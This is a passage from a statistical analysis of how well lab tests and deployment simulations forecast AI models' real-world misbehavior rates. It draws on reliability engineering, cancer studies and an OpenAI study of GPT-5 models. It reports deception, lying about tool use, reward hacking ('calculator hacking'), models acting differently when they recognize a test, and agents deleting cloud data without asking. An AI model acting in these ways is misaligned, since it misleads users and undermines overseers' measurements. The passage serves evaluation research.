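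The variation also lowers the forecast of field failures. At the time the last of the eight lab units failed, the fitted curves give 82% failures in the lab and about 5% in the field. The field figure would be about 12% if every field unit had the average Z. In the fitted model, units in harsh conditions fail early, and the remaining units have much lower hazards. Ye and colleagues conclude that assuming uniform conditions makes the predicted number of returns too low, but for Appliance B, with the average hazard held fixed, it makes the number too high.

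Z describes differences between customers of one product, whereas τ in the AI model describes differences between transfer factors. Ye and colleagues have only one product with both lab and field data, so they can't estimate how much the distribution of Z changes from one product to the next. They assume the distribution stays the same and use it to plan tests for the product's next generation. They don't compare a forecast with that generation's later returns.

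Some well-known forecasts from accelerated tests failed badly. Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, describes a refrigerator compressor that General Electric stopped testing after a year without failures, an example of the zero lab count discussed earlier. By 1987 more than a million were in service. The first failed after a year and a half, nearly all would have failed early, and the replacements cost the company over $450 million. AT&T installed hundreds of thousands of batteries in the 1970s after an accelerated test predicted a life of 70 years. Problems began in 1978, and the company had to replace a large proportion of them. Meeker chose these cases because they were disasters, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

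### The Stryker's two test phases

In US military testing, a factor also relates the results of two phases. In developmental tests, engineers check a vehicle against its specifications under controlled conditions. In operational tests, soldiers use it under conditions as close as possible to real missions. Operational tests are shorter and expensive, and the standard analysis uses only their results. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) has found that only about half of the systems under Pentagon oversight meet their reliability requirements.

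In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues analyze developmental and operational tests of the Stryker, a family of armored vehicles that share a chassis. They count system aborts, failures serious enough to take a vehicle out of service. The table gives their 2003 data and their estimates of the mean miles between aborts in operational conditions. The rate ratio is the operational abort rate divided by the developmental one, calculated directly from the counts.

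| Vehicle | Developmental aborts / miles | Operational aborts / miles | Rate ratio | Mean miles, operational data alone | Mean miles, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitank | 17 / 30,086 | 12 / 10,334 | 2.1 | 861 | 1,541 |
| Commander's | 11 / 24,160 | 1 / 8,494 | 0.3 | 8,494 | 2,664 |
| Engineer | 35 / 25,095 | 13 / 3,771 | 2.5 | 290 | 608 |
| Fire support | 11 / 24,385 | 1 / 2,306 | 1.0 | 2,306 | 2,114 |
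| Infantry carrier | 39 / 61,623 | 35 / 29,982 | 1.8 | 857 | 1,302 |
| Mortar carrier | 7 / 3,702 | 4 / 4,521 | 0.5 | 1,130 | 1,175 |
| Reconnaissance | 11 / 23,742 | 2 / 5,374 | 0.8 | 2,687 | 2,130 |
| Medical | no data | 0 / 1,967 | none | none | 2,529 |

Their Bayesian model draws the vehicles' typical distances between aborts from a common distribution, then multiplies all of them by a single factor for the move to operational conditions. The estimated factor is 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.26. This estimate implies that distances between aborts are about 17% shorter in operational use, a transfer factor for failures of about 1.2. Dickinson and colleagues report that reliability in a typical vehicle program falls by 20 to 50%.

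Combining the data helps most with the Commander's Vehicle. Its operational estimate of 8,494 miles is based on a single abort, and the 95% interval runs from 1,525 to 335,495 miles. Its developmental estimate was below 2,200 miles, and the Army made no major changes between the phases. The combined estimate is a more believable 2,664 miles, with an interval from 1,291 to 5,346. The Medical Evacuation Vehicle had no aborts and no developmental data, so its estimate comes largely from the other seven vehicles.

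The analysis models the vehicles' reliability hierarchically but gives them all the same transfer factor, which is equivalent to setting τ to zero. The raw ratios in the table range from 0.3 to 2.5, though several depend on very few aborts. If abort rates were constant and the true ratio were the same for all seven vehicles, chance would produce this much scatter about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that the true ratio varies between vehicles, but it hardly justifies assuming that there is no variation.

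The combined estimates are also much more favorable than the operational data for the three vehicles with the most operational aborts. The Army requires a mean of 1,000 miles between aborts. The infantry carrier falls short on its operational data alone, with 857 miles, but passes with 1,302 when Dickinson and colleagues combine the phases. Part of the difference comes from their choice of a Weibull distribution in which an abort becomes less likely the farther a vehicle has driven since the last one. Many operational runs ended before an abort, and these runs raise the estimate more under this distribution. A simpler calculation with constant abort rates and one shared ratio gives the infantry carrier about 930 miles, so whether this vehicle, the best measured of the group, meets the requirement depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

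Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, use constant failure rates for the same vehicles but restrict the factor to values between 0 and 1, so reliability can't improve in operational use. The model with the unrestricted factor gave improvement a 17% chance. In a second, hypothetical example, engineers repair faults between three test phases, and the model assumes that repairs can only reduce failure rates. The estimated distance between failures rises from about 50 miles to 60 and then 90 for all four vehicles, whereas the standard analysis finds improvement across the phases for only two of them. Fronczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption makes improvement certain. An AI developer who assumed that new safety training never makes a model worse would likewise find steady improvement.

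In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) estimate the Stryker's reliability with several Bayesian methods and measure how each assumption affects the estimate. They find Bayesian methods promising but stress that defensible results need carefully justified assumptions. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, tells analysts to avoid priors so strong that operational data would barely change the estimate.

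How well test results carry over also depends on what is being measured. A National Academies report on the Stryker explains that evidence about whether the vehicle fits into a transport aircraft is valid from a training exercise or from either test phase. Data on survivability and effectiveness are harder to combine because both depend on the situation. For AI, results on whether a model knows how to do something harmful may carry over more easily than results on how often it does so.

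### Cancer risk across species

Toxicologists usually have plenty of data on animals and cells but little on people. DuMouchel and Harris (1983), in *Bayes Methods for Combining the Results of Cancer Studies in Humans and Other Species*, estimate the lung cancer risk from environmental emissions by pooling experiments on many substances and species. They arrange the results in a table, with a row for each substance and a column for each species or test system. Each entry is the logarithm of the slope of the dose-response curve, which measures how quickly the effect grows with the dose:

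log slope = substance effect + test-system effect + interaction

If every interaction were zero, the ratio of two substances' potencies would be the same in every column. If roofing tar were three times as potent as diesel exhaust in mice, it would also be three times as potent in people. People could still be far less sensitive than mice to both, because the test-system effect would account for that difference. The interaction measures how far a substance departs from this pattern. DuMouchel and Harris describe it as an "error of uncertain relevance", separate from the sampling error within each experiment. Testing more mice would reduce the sampling error but not the interaction.

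The same table could have a row for each AI model and columns for the lab and the field. The logarithm of a model's transfer factor is the difference between its two entries. The model's own effect cancels, leaving the difference between the column effects, which is μ, plus the difference between the two interactions. If the interactions are independent and each has standard deviation σ, τ equals √2 × σ.

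With several test suites, the table would have several lab columns, and a developer could estimate σ from the disagreement between them before having any field data. But this requires a strong exchangeability assumption. DuMouchel and Harris say in their reply to critics that inconsistencies among animal tests are "just as informative" as inconsistencies between animals and people. They suspected that cigarette smoke differed from the other substances, but they did not want to build a vague belief into the analysis and considered exchangeability a reasonable starting point. This assumption seems optimistic for AI because test suites often share artificial prompts, graders and software, so they could agree closely with one another and all be wrong about real use.

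In *Comment*, a published response, Kass (1983) calls this assumption probably the most important cause for concern. Substances and species may form groups with similar members, but toxicologists may not know which belong together. He also objects to the precision of the results. For roofing tar, the human data alone gave a standard deviation of 1.41. Pooling reduced it to 1.02, as if the human study had been nearly twice as large. After DuMouchel and Harris also used the data to select a more consistent set of entries, it fell to 0.74, as if the study had been 3.6 times as large. Kass does not accept this last figure, because they used the same data both to choose the model and to draw the conclusion.

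His remedy is to mix the pooled result with the original human estimate, after widening that estimate's uncertainty to allow for flaws in the observational data. This leaves some probability that the other experiments are irrelevant.

Experiments on closely related animals give some idea of how well such predictions work. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) compared rats, mice and hamsters under similar conditions. A chemical that caused cancer in one species also caused it in a second about 75% of the time. Predicting human risk is presumably harder, since it also requires extrapolating from nearly toxic doses to the low levels people encounter.

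### Priors that discount outside data

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they add patients from earlier trials to the control group of a new one. The earlier patients make the estimate more precise, but they can bias it if treatment or patient selection has changed. Three kinds of prior reduce the weight of the earlier data, and all three could apply to AI misbehavior.

Suppose an older AI model produced 60 misbehaviors in 1,000,000 turns, or 6 per 100,000. A developer wants to combine this count with data from a new model's first 100,000 turns to estimate the new model's misbehavior rate.

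A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. For a Poisson count, this multiplies both the events and the exposure by a. With a = 0.1, 60 misbehaviors in 1,000,000 turns of old data are treated as 6 in 100,000. If the analyst fixes a in advance, the old data keep the same weight even when they conflict badly with the new count. The analyst can instead estimate a, but a single pair of datasets contains little information about it.

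A commensurate prior centers the new log rate on the old one and treats the likely gap between them as unknown:

log q(new) ∼ Normal(log q(old), κ)

A small κ keeps the new estimate close to the old rate. If the new count is far from the old one, large values of κ become more plausible, and the old data lose influence. κ resembles τ in the hierarchical model, but with only two rates to compare, the result depends heavily on the prior on κ.

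A meta-analytic-predictive prior comes from a hierarchical model of several earlier trials, whose prediction for the next trial becomes that trial's prior. The robust version adds a vague second component, often given 10 to 50% of the prior probability, in case the new trial differs from all the earlier ones. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards whichever component predicted the new count better. Kass suggested a similar mixture for roofing tar.

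The next table shows the estimated rate per 100,000 turns for two possible new counts. The commensurate prior uses the normal approximation and a half-normal prior with scale 1 for κ. With only one earlier AI model, the robust mixture gives 80% of the probability to the old count at full strength. The other 20% goes to a vague distribution with the same mean that carries only as much information as one misbehavior.

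| Method | New count: 8 in 100,000 | New count: 20 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New count alone | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Old and new counts added together | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Power prior, a = 0.1 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Commensurate prior | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| Robust mixture | 6.3 | 17.9 |

When the new count is 8, which is compatible with the old rate, the robust mixture's estimate stays close to the old data, and the probability of the old-data component rises from 80% to 91%. When the new count is 20, that probability drops below 1%, and the estimate moves most of the way to the new count. With the same new count, the fixed power prior gives 13, a rate that neither the old count nor the new one supports.

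But none of these priors can correct for a conflict between the old and new data until the new data show one. Suppose the new model's true rate is 20 per 100,000 and the developer has only 5,000 turns, with one misbehavior, the average number at that rate. One misbehavior in 5,000 turns is also quite likely at the old rate, so the probability of the old-data component rises to 83%, and the estimate is 6.6 per 100,000, about a third of the true rate. These priors protect the estimate well once there are enough field data to do without the old count, but poorly in the first days after release, when the developer most needs the forecast.

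### What is different about AI models

AI developers get field data within weeks of release, while manufacturers can wait years for warranty returns to accumulate. But developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement may change which failures occur and how often. The Stryker stayed nearly the same between its two test phases, whereas a new AI model is more like a vehicle with a new engine. Even a precise factor from the last release could therefore be a poor guide to the next.

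Meeker and colleagues can carry customers' habits over from one appliance to the next because a better turbine probably doesn't change how much people use the machine. But a new AI model's abilities affect how people use it. People give a more capable model longer and harder tasks, and those who want forbidden output can look for new ways to get it, so a distribution of use estimated from the previous model would be out of date from the start.

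Unlike a turbine, an AI model may also recognize a test and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves half as often when it recognizes a test, and the share of trials it recognizes rises from 20% in one release to 80% in the next. The lab rate would fall by a third while the field rate stayed the same, so the transfer factor would rise by half. A developer using the old factor would mistake the lower lab rate for a real improvement and forecast a third less misbehavior than users would see.

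## Forecasts checked against ChatGPT traffic

In the ChatGPT study, the most detailed public test of forecasts for AI misbehavior, Williams and colleagues compared three ways to predict how often a new model will misbehave in deployment. Deployment simulation generates the next reply in past conversations with the unreleased model and counts the misbehavior. The Challenging Prompts forecast uses a regression to convert test scores into deployment rates. The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one did. The simulation did better than the regression, but over all 20 categories of misbehavior it did not do better than using the previous model's rate.

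### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI randomly samples user messages from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to the sampled message. For GPT-5.4, the conversations came from users of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader labels these simulated replies for each category of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, so the forecast and the rate in deployment use the same definition of misbehavior and are both measured per turn.

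Because the simulation tests the new model on a random sample of past traffic, its transfer factor should be near one. The factor can differ from one if people use the new model differently or if the simulated product doesn't work like the real one. The earlier turns of each conversation also contain the old model's replies, and no user responds to the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but this brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

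The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they reply. Besides the exclusions mentioned earlier, the sample leaves out employees' conversations, Temporary Chats, other companies' use of the models through the API, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sample therefore provides little evidence about agents.

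Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate and harassment. Eight cover misaligned behavior, mostly deception. For example, a model may invent a tool's output or present something as true that contradicts its reasoning. The remaining category is evaluation awareness, which the grader records when the model's reasoning states that the conversation is a test.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

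The table gives rates per 100,000 turns for seven of the categories. Challenging Prompts forecasts exist only for disallowed content.

| Category | GPT-5.2 field rate | Simulation forecast | Challenging Prompts forecast | GPT-5.4 field rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
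| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | none | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the simulation's median error as 1.5-fold. If the true rate were 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, however, the published rates imply that using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would also have given a median error of about 1.5-fold. Calculator hacking and lying about tools both became about three times as common between the two models. The simulation forecast the increase in lying about tools almost exactly but completely missed the increase in calculator hacking.

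Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before the release. They expected the simulation to forecast more accurately than both the previous model's rate and Challenging Prompts. They also expected no new kind of misaligned behavior to appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns.

The original forecasts date from March 6, 2026. The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the field results. After seeing the results, the team found that a programming error had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. They also found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's field rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates seem less predictive than they were. The next table shows in how many categories the simulation scored better, along with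 the p-value for its average lead.

| Forecasts | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, after release | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| April 20, mistakes corrected | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts the team completed before release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Correcting the one mistyped rate was enough to turn a slight average lead over the previous model's rates into a slight deficit.

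OpenAI's announcement presents the results more favorably than the paper does. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision after release. The company also compares the simulation with the previous model's rates only in categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, and leaves out the overall comparison across all 20 categories.

The p-value of 0.66 does not show that the two methods are equally good, because the test depends so much on three categories that it could easily miss a real advantage. The registered score averages over replies, so common misbehavior counts for much more than rare misbehavior. The simulation's forecast was 3.5 times too low for extremism and 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts, yet the error for fabricated facts worsened its score about forty times as much. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily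 against the simulation, and lying about tools counted heavily in its favor.

The audit found no new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real traffic, as the team had expected. A new behavior at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 turns. The conclusion assumes that the audit finds every new behavior that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is that the audit detected one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, in a retrospective test.

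### Forecasting large changes

In the study's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where the field rate of a disallowed-content category changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories with changes of that size, the simulation was correct in 84% of cases.

In 13 cases from three releases, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the six errors for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where no model had failed the test. The scores were therefore tied, and Williams and colleagues counted ties as wrong. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right 9 times and Challenging Prompts 7. They disagreed only twice, both times about violent wrongdoing. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging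 Prompts 16. The simulation looks better, but the two methods would lead a developer to different conclusions less often than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was also closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This split favors the simulation, because the previous model's rate is off by at least 1.5-fold in every category of the first group. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much. Still, repeating the previous rate can never predict an increase, and the main reason to make forecasts is to predict large increases.

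### Why a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks

Across 60 category-deployment pairs, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates. Much of this probably reflects lasting differences between categories. Models conceal uncertainty far more often than they produce extremist content, for example, and GPT-5.4's rates in deployment range from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. A forecaster who knew only which categories are usually common and which are rare would also get a high correlation.

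GPT-5.4's published rates support this explanation. They correlate at 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and at 0.87 with GPT-5.2's field rates, so a developer with field data from earlier models can get most of this correlation without the simulation.

Correlating the forecast change since GPT-5.2 with the actual change removes the lasting differences. The correlation is about 0.4, or about 0.7 without calculator hacking. Both figures are somewhat too high because sampling noise in GPT-5.2's rates affects both changes. Even so, the simulation seems to provide some information about how a new model differs from its predecessor, which a forecaster lacks before release.

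### The Challenging Prompts regression

The regression is the closest published counterpart of the hierarchical model's link, with a separate line for each category:

log(field rate) = slope × log(lab rate) + intercept

Evaluation and deployment rates can be only weakly linked, as they are for hate. GPT-5 failed 11.7% of the evaluation trials and produced 11.4 hateful replies per 100,000 in deployment. GPT-5.2 failed only 2.1% of the trials but had a higher deployment rate, 17.8 per 100,000. GPT-5.1 had the highest rates in both settings, at 15.9% and 38.0 per 100,000. A line fitted to these three points on log-log axes has a slope of about 0.16, so a tenfold fall in the evaluation rate predicts a fall of only about 30% in the deployment rate.

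For sexual content and violent wrongdoing, refitting the lines to the published rates gives negative slopes, about −1.0 and −0.6, which imply that a model that does worse on the test will misbehave less in real use. GPT-5.4 failed the sexual content test more often than GPT-5.2 (6.7% against 3.9%), so the regression forecast a fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 110.2. Pooling the slopes across categories, as suggested earlier, would have raised these two slopes.

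Lab tests with zero failures caused the largest forecast errors. GPT-5.4 failed no trials for non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast extended the line far below the earlier models' lab rates. The actual rate was 16 times the forecast. For extremism, none of the earlier models had failed a trial, so the slope of the line was meaningless.

Some of the regression's poor performance therefore comes from the way the team fitted it. Williams and colleagues showed that the simulation did better than nine separate regression lines, each fitted to three points, but a better statistical model might forecast more accurately from the same test scores.

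### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, or exploiting the training signal instead of doing the task as intended. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misaligned behavior that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic during the period. Their audit, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment, would have found the behavior before release.

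Detecting calculator hacking was easier than forecasting its rate. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have given a figure too low by a factor of only 3.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far a developer can rely on the simulation in its current form.

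To find the cause, they ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own real conversations. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast / field rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / field rate)

Both simulations use GPT-5.4 and the same software, so the first factor on the right measures the effect of taking conversations from GPT-5.2's users. In the other factor, both sets of conversations come from GPT-5.4's own users, so it measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real product. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

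The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment accounts for an error of at least eightfold in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. They are probably right that such errors are easier to reduce than errors from changes in what users ask. But all four models belong to one series, and the researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model with very different abilities.

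Field rates also change while a single model is in use. In the median category, rates varied more within one deployment than between successive deployments, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated its system prompts, the standing instructions added to each conversation, during the same periods, so the changes may not be due to user behavior. Sampling conversations from the most recent weeks might improve the forecasts. The hierarchical model therefore simplifies by giving each AI model a single field rate, and part of the scatter in transfer factors may depend on when the developer took the sample.

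### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

Simulated conversations should also give a model fewer signs that it is in a test. To check this, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming (reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the reply).

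| Source of conversations | Identified as a test when asked | States that it is in a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The simulation is much closer to real use than the artificial tests. The copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have recognized the tests mainly from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

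These measurements don't explain the gap between Challenging Prompts and real use, because the comparison didn't include Challenging Prompts. OpenAI notes in its announcement that tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. The gap most likely comes from the choice of difficult prompts. Test awareness would normally have the opposite effect, since a model that recognizes a test has a reason to behave better.

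### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat the study because ChatGPT conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

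Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower field rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These are good results for conversations that were two to three years old, but an auditor choosing between two models this way would still often be wrong.

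The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the test to GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. It covers 19 categories, including biological risks, which the paper leaves out. The logarithms of the WildChat and field rates had a correlation of 0.65, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.2, so the rates were close to proportional. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the field rate, roughly the scatter that a τ of 1.2 would produce.

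Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, which removes the differences between categories that inflate the overall correlation. The average rank correlation between WildChat and the field was 0.57. This is better evidence that the method can distinguish between models than the overall correlation is, although five models from one company are a small sample.

The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold that the same post gives for all eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agent-related ones. With that overall average, the average error for those six could be at most five or six times that of the others. The two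 numbers must come from different kinds of average, and the 37 probably reflects a few extreme misses. Poor forecasts for these categories are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and few involve tools.

Most outside auditors also can't see a model's reasoning. In the paper, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. The post gives 3.6-fold and 4.0-fold, and attributes such discrepancies to its additional models. Without the reasoning, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because the grader needs to know how uncertain the model was.

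Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, and the two tests ranked them in almost the same order. Without misbehavior rates in deployment from the other companies, this shows only that the two tests agree.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Giving an unreleased model real access could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. The simulator could use the original task record, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past tool responses and read-only network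 services.

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same final turn and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time with none of these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. But realistic conversations don't guarantee accurate misbehavior rates. A more direct test used GPT-5.4 to simulate its own traffic, and the resulting misbehavior rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

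### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but there is little public information about how they turned out. In April 2026 OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.4 to forecast GPT-5.5's rates, including 56 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. It called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". It also expected the actual rates to be lower, because the forecasts did not account for ChatGPT's other safeguards.

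Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its simulation software too much. The card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, compared with the 56 forecast for GPT-5.5. It reports no significant difference in harassment between the simulations of the two models, so most of the fall presumably comes from a change in how OpenAI measures the rate. An analyst who combined the two forecasts in one hierarchical model would mistake this measurement change for an improvement in behavior.

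The GPT-5.6 card improves the method in one respect. OpenAI compares simulations of the new and old models, so any error that affects both equally cancels out. OpenAI found two significant changes in disallowed content: a 40% increase in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, up to two such results would be expected by chance.

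OpenAI also checked the simulation by letting GPT-5.5 rewrite its own real conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. To judge whether such errors are just noise, it adds the sampling variances of the two log counts:

variance of log(simulated rate / field rate) ≈ 1 / simulated events + 1 / field events

With ten events in each sample, even a perfect simulation would be off by more than a factor of 2.1 about one time in ten. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be noise, but several errors for misaligned behavior were too large.

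In the card, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol agents will take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 agents. One example of such an action is deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model. This is a useful check on the simulation, but the card doesn't give a pair of rates that could be used to calculate a transfer factor.

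OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. For disallowed content in chat, OpenAI gives scores on challenging prompts but does not forecast how often such content will appear in deployment.

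## Transfer factors calculated from the published rates

The transfer factors, spreads and typical errors in this section are new calculations from the lab and field rates that Williams and colleagues list for four GPT-5 models. Each spread is a standard deviation on the log scale, and each typical error is the geometric mean of the errors across categories.

### Challenging Prompts

The table shows each model's transfer factors, with field rates counted per turn.

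| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1/1,030 | 1/420 | 1/118 | 1/146 | 1.00 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1/375 | 1/930 | 1/125 | 1/276 | 0.83 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1/51 | 1/208 | 1/84 | 1/182 | 0.66 |
| Self-harm | 1/910 | 1/1,310 | 1/940 | 1/350 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 1/78 | 1/125 | 1/44 | 1/61 | 0.44 |
| Harassment | 1/750 | 1/420 | 1/340 | 1/330 | 0.38 |
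| Violence | 1/1,180 | 1/1,280 | 1/800 | 1/1,230 | 0.22 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1/370 | 1/690 | 1/580 | no lab failures | |
| Extremism | no lab failures | no lab failures | no lab failures | no lab failures | |

For hate, the factor rose almost ninefold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. A developer who had measured it on GPT-5 and assumed it was constant would have forecast about 2 hateful replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 17.8. The factor for harassment was much steadier, and its last three values are within 1.3-fold of one another. The factors for sexual content also varied less than those for hate, but they are several times larger than those for harassment. Apparently, either OpenAI's test for sexual content is closer to what users ask for, or users ask for such content more often.

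Seven categories have a factor for all four models, which is enough to split the scatter as described earlier. The spread is about 0.95 between categories, 0.35 between AI models and 0.53 for the remainder, for a total τ of 1.14. The hypothetical example was fairly realistic, with spreads of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.45. If these estimated spreads and the category averages were known exactly, a new AI model's factor in a familiar category would have a 95% chance of being within a factor of 3.5 of the category's average. For a new category, the 95% range would be about 9-fold in each direction.

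The estimate for AI models is the weakest of the three. It comes from only four average factors, one per model (1/380, 1/490, 1/200 and 1/250), so the true spread between models could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5. All four factors come from one company, which uses the same family of tests and graders, so factors from several companies would probably vary more.

A more serious problem is that, within a category, the transfer factor varies more between models than the field rate does (a spread of 0.64 against 0.43). Dividing by the lab rate therefore adds to the differences between models, which it should remove. Forecasting GPT-5.4's field rates by multiplying its lab rates by the average factors of the three earlier models gives a typical error of 1.67-fold across the seven categories. The typical error is 1.55-fold for the published regression and 1.45-fold for repeating GPT-5.2's field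 rates. The Challenging Prompts scores therefore seem useful mainly when a developer has no earlier field rate for the category.

Some of this extra variation comes from small tests. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both failed 0.9% of trials in the test for sexual content involving minors. If the test has about 115 prompts, as the scores suggest, 0.9% is a single failure. One more failure would have halved GPT-5.2's factor from 1/125 to 1/250. Rounding the scores to a tenth of a percentage point has a much smaller effect.

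The scores also change after publication. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card, the source of the scores used here, lists a hate failure rate of 2.1% for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.5 card, published seven weeks later, lists 7.3% for the same model, which would change the factor from 1/118 to about 1/410. For GPT-5.1, the failure rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 16.3% to 1.0%. OpenAI says in the card that it tests the latest versions of older models and that results vary somewhat between runs. In the GPT-5.6 card, it adds that policies, graders and datasets change too, and warns against comparing scores from different cards. An analyst who took each model's lab rate from its own launch card would include all these changes in τ.

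### Deployment simulation

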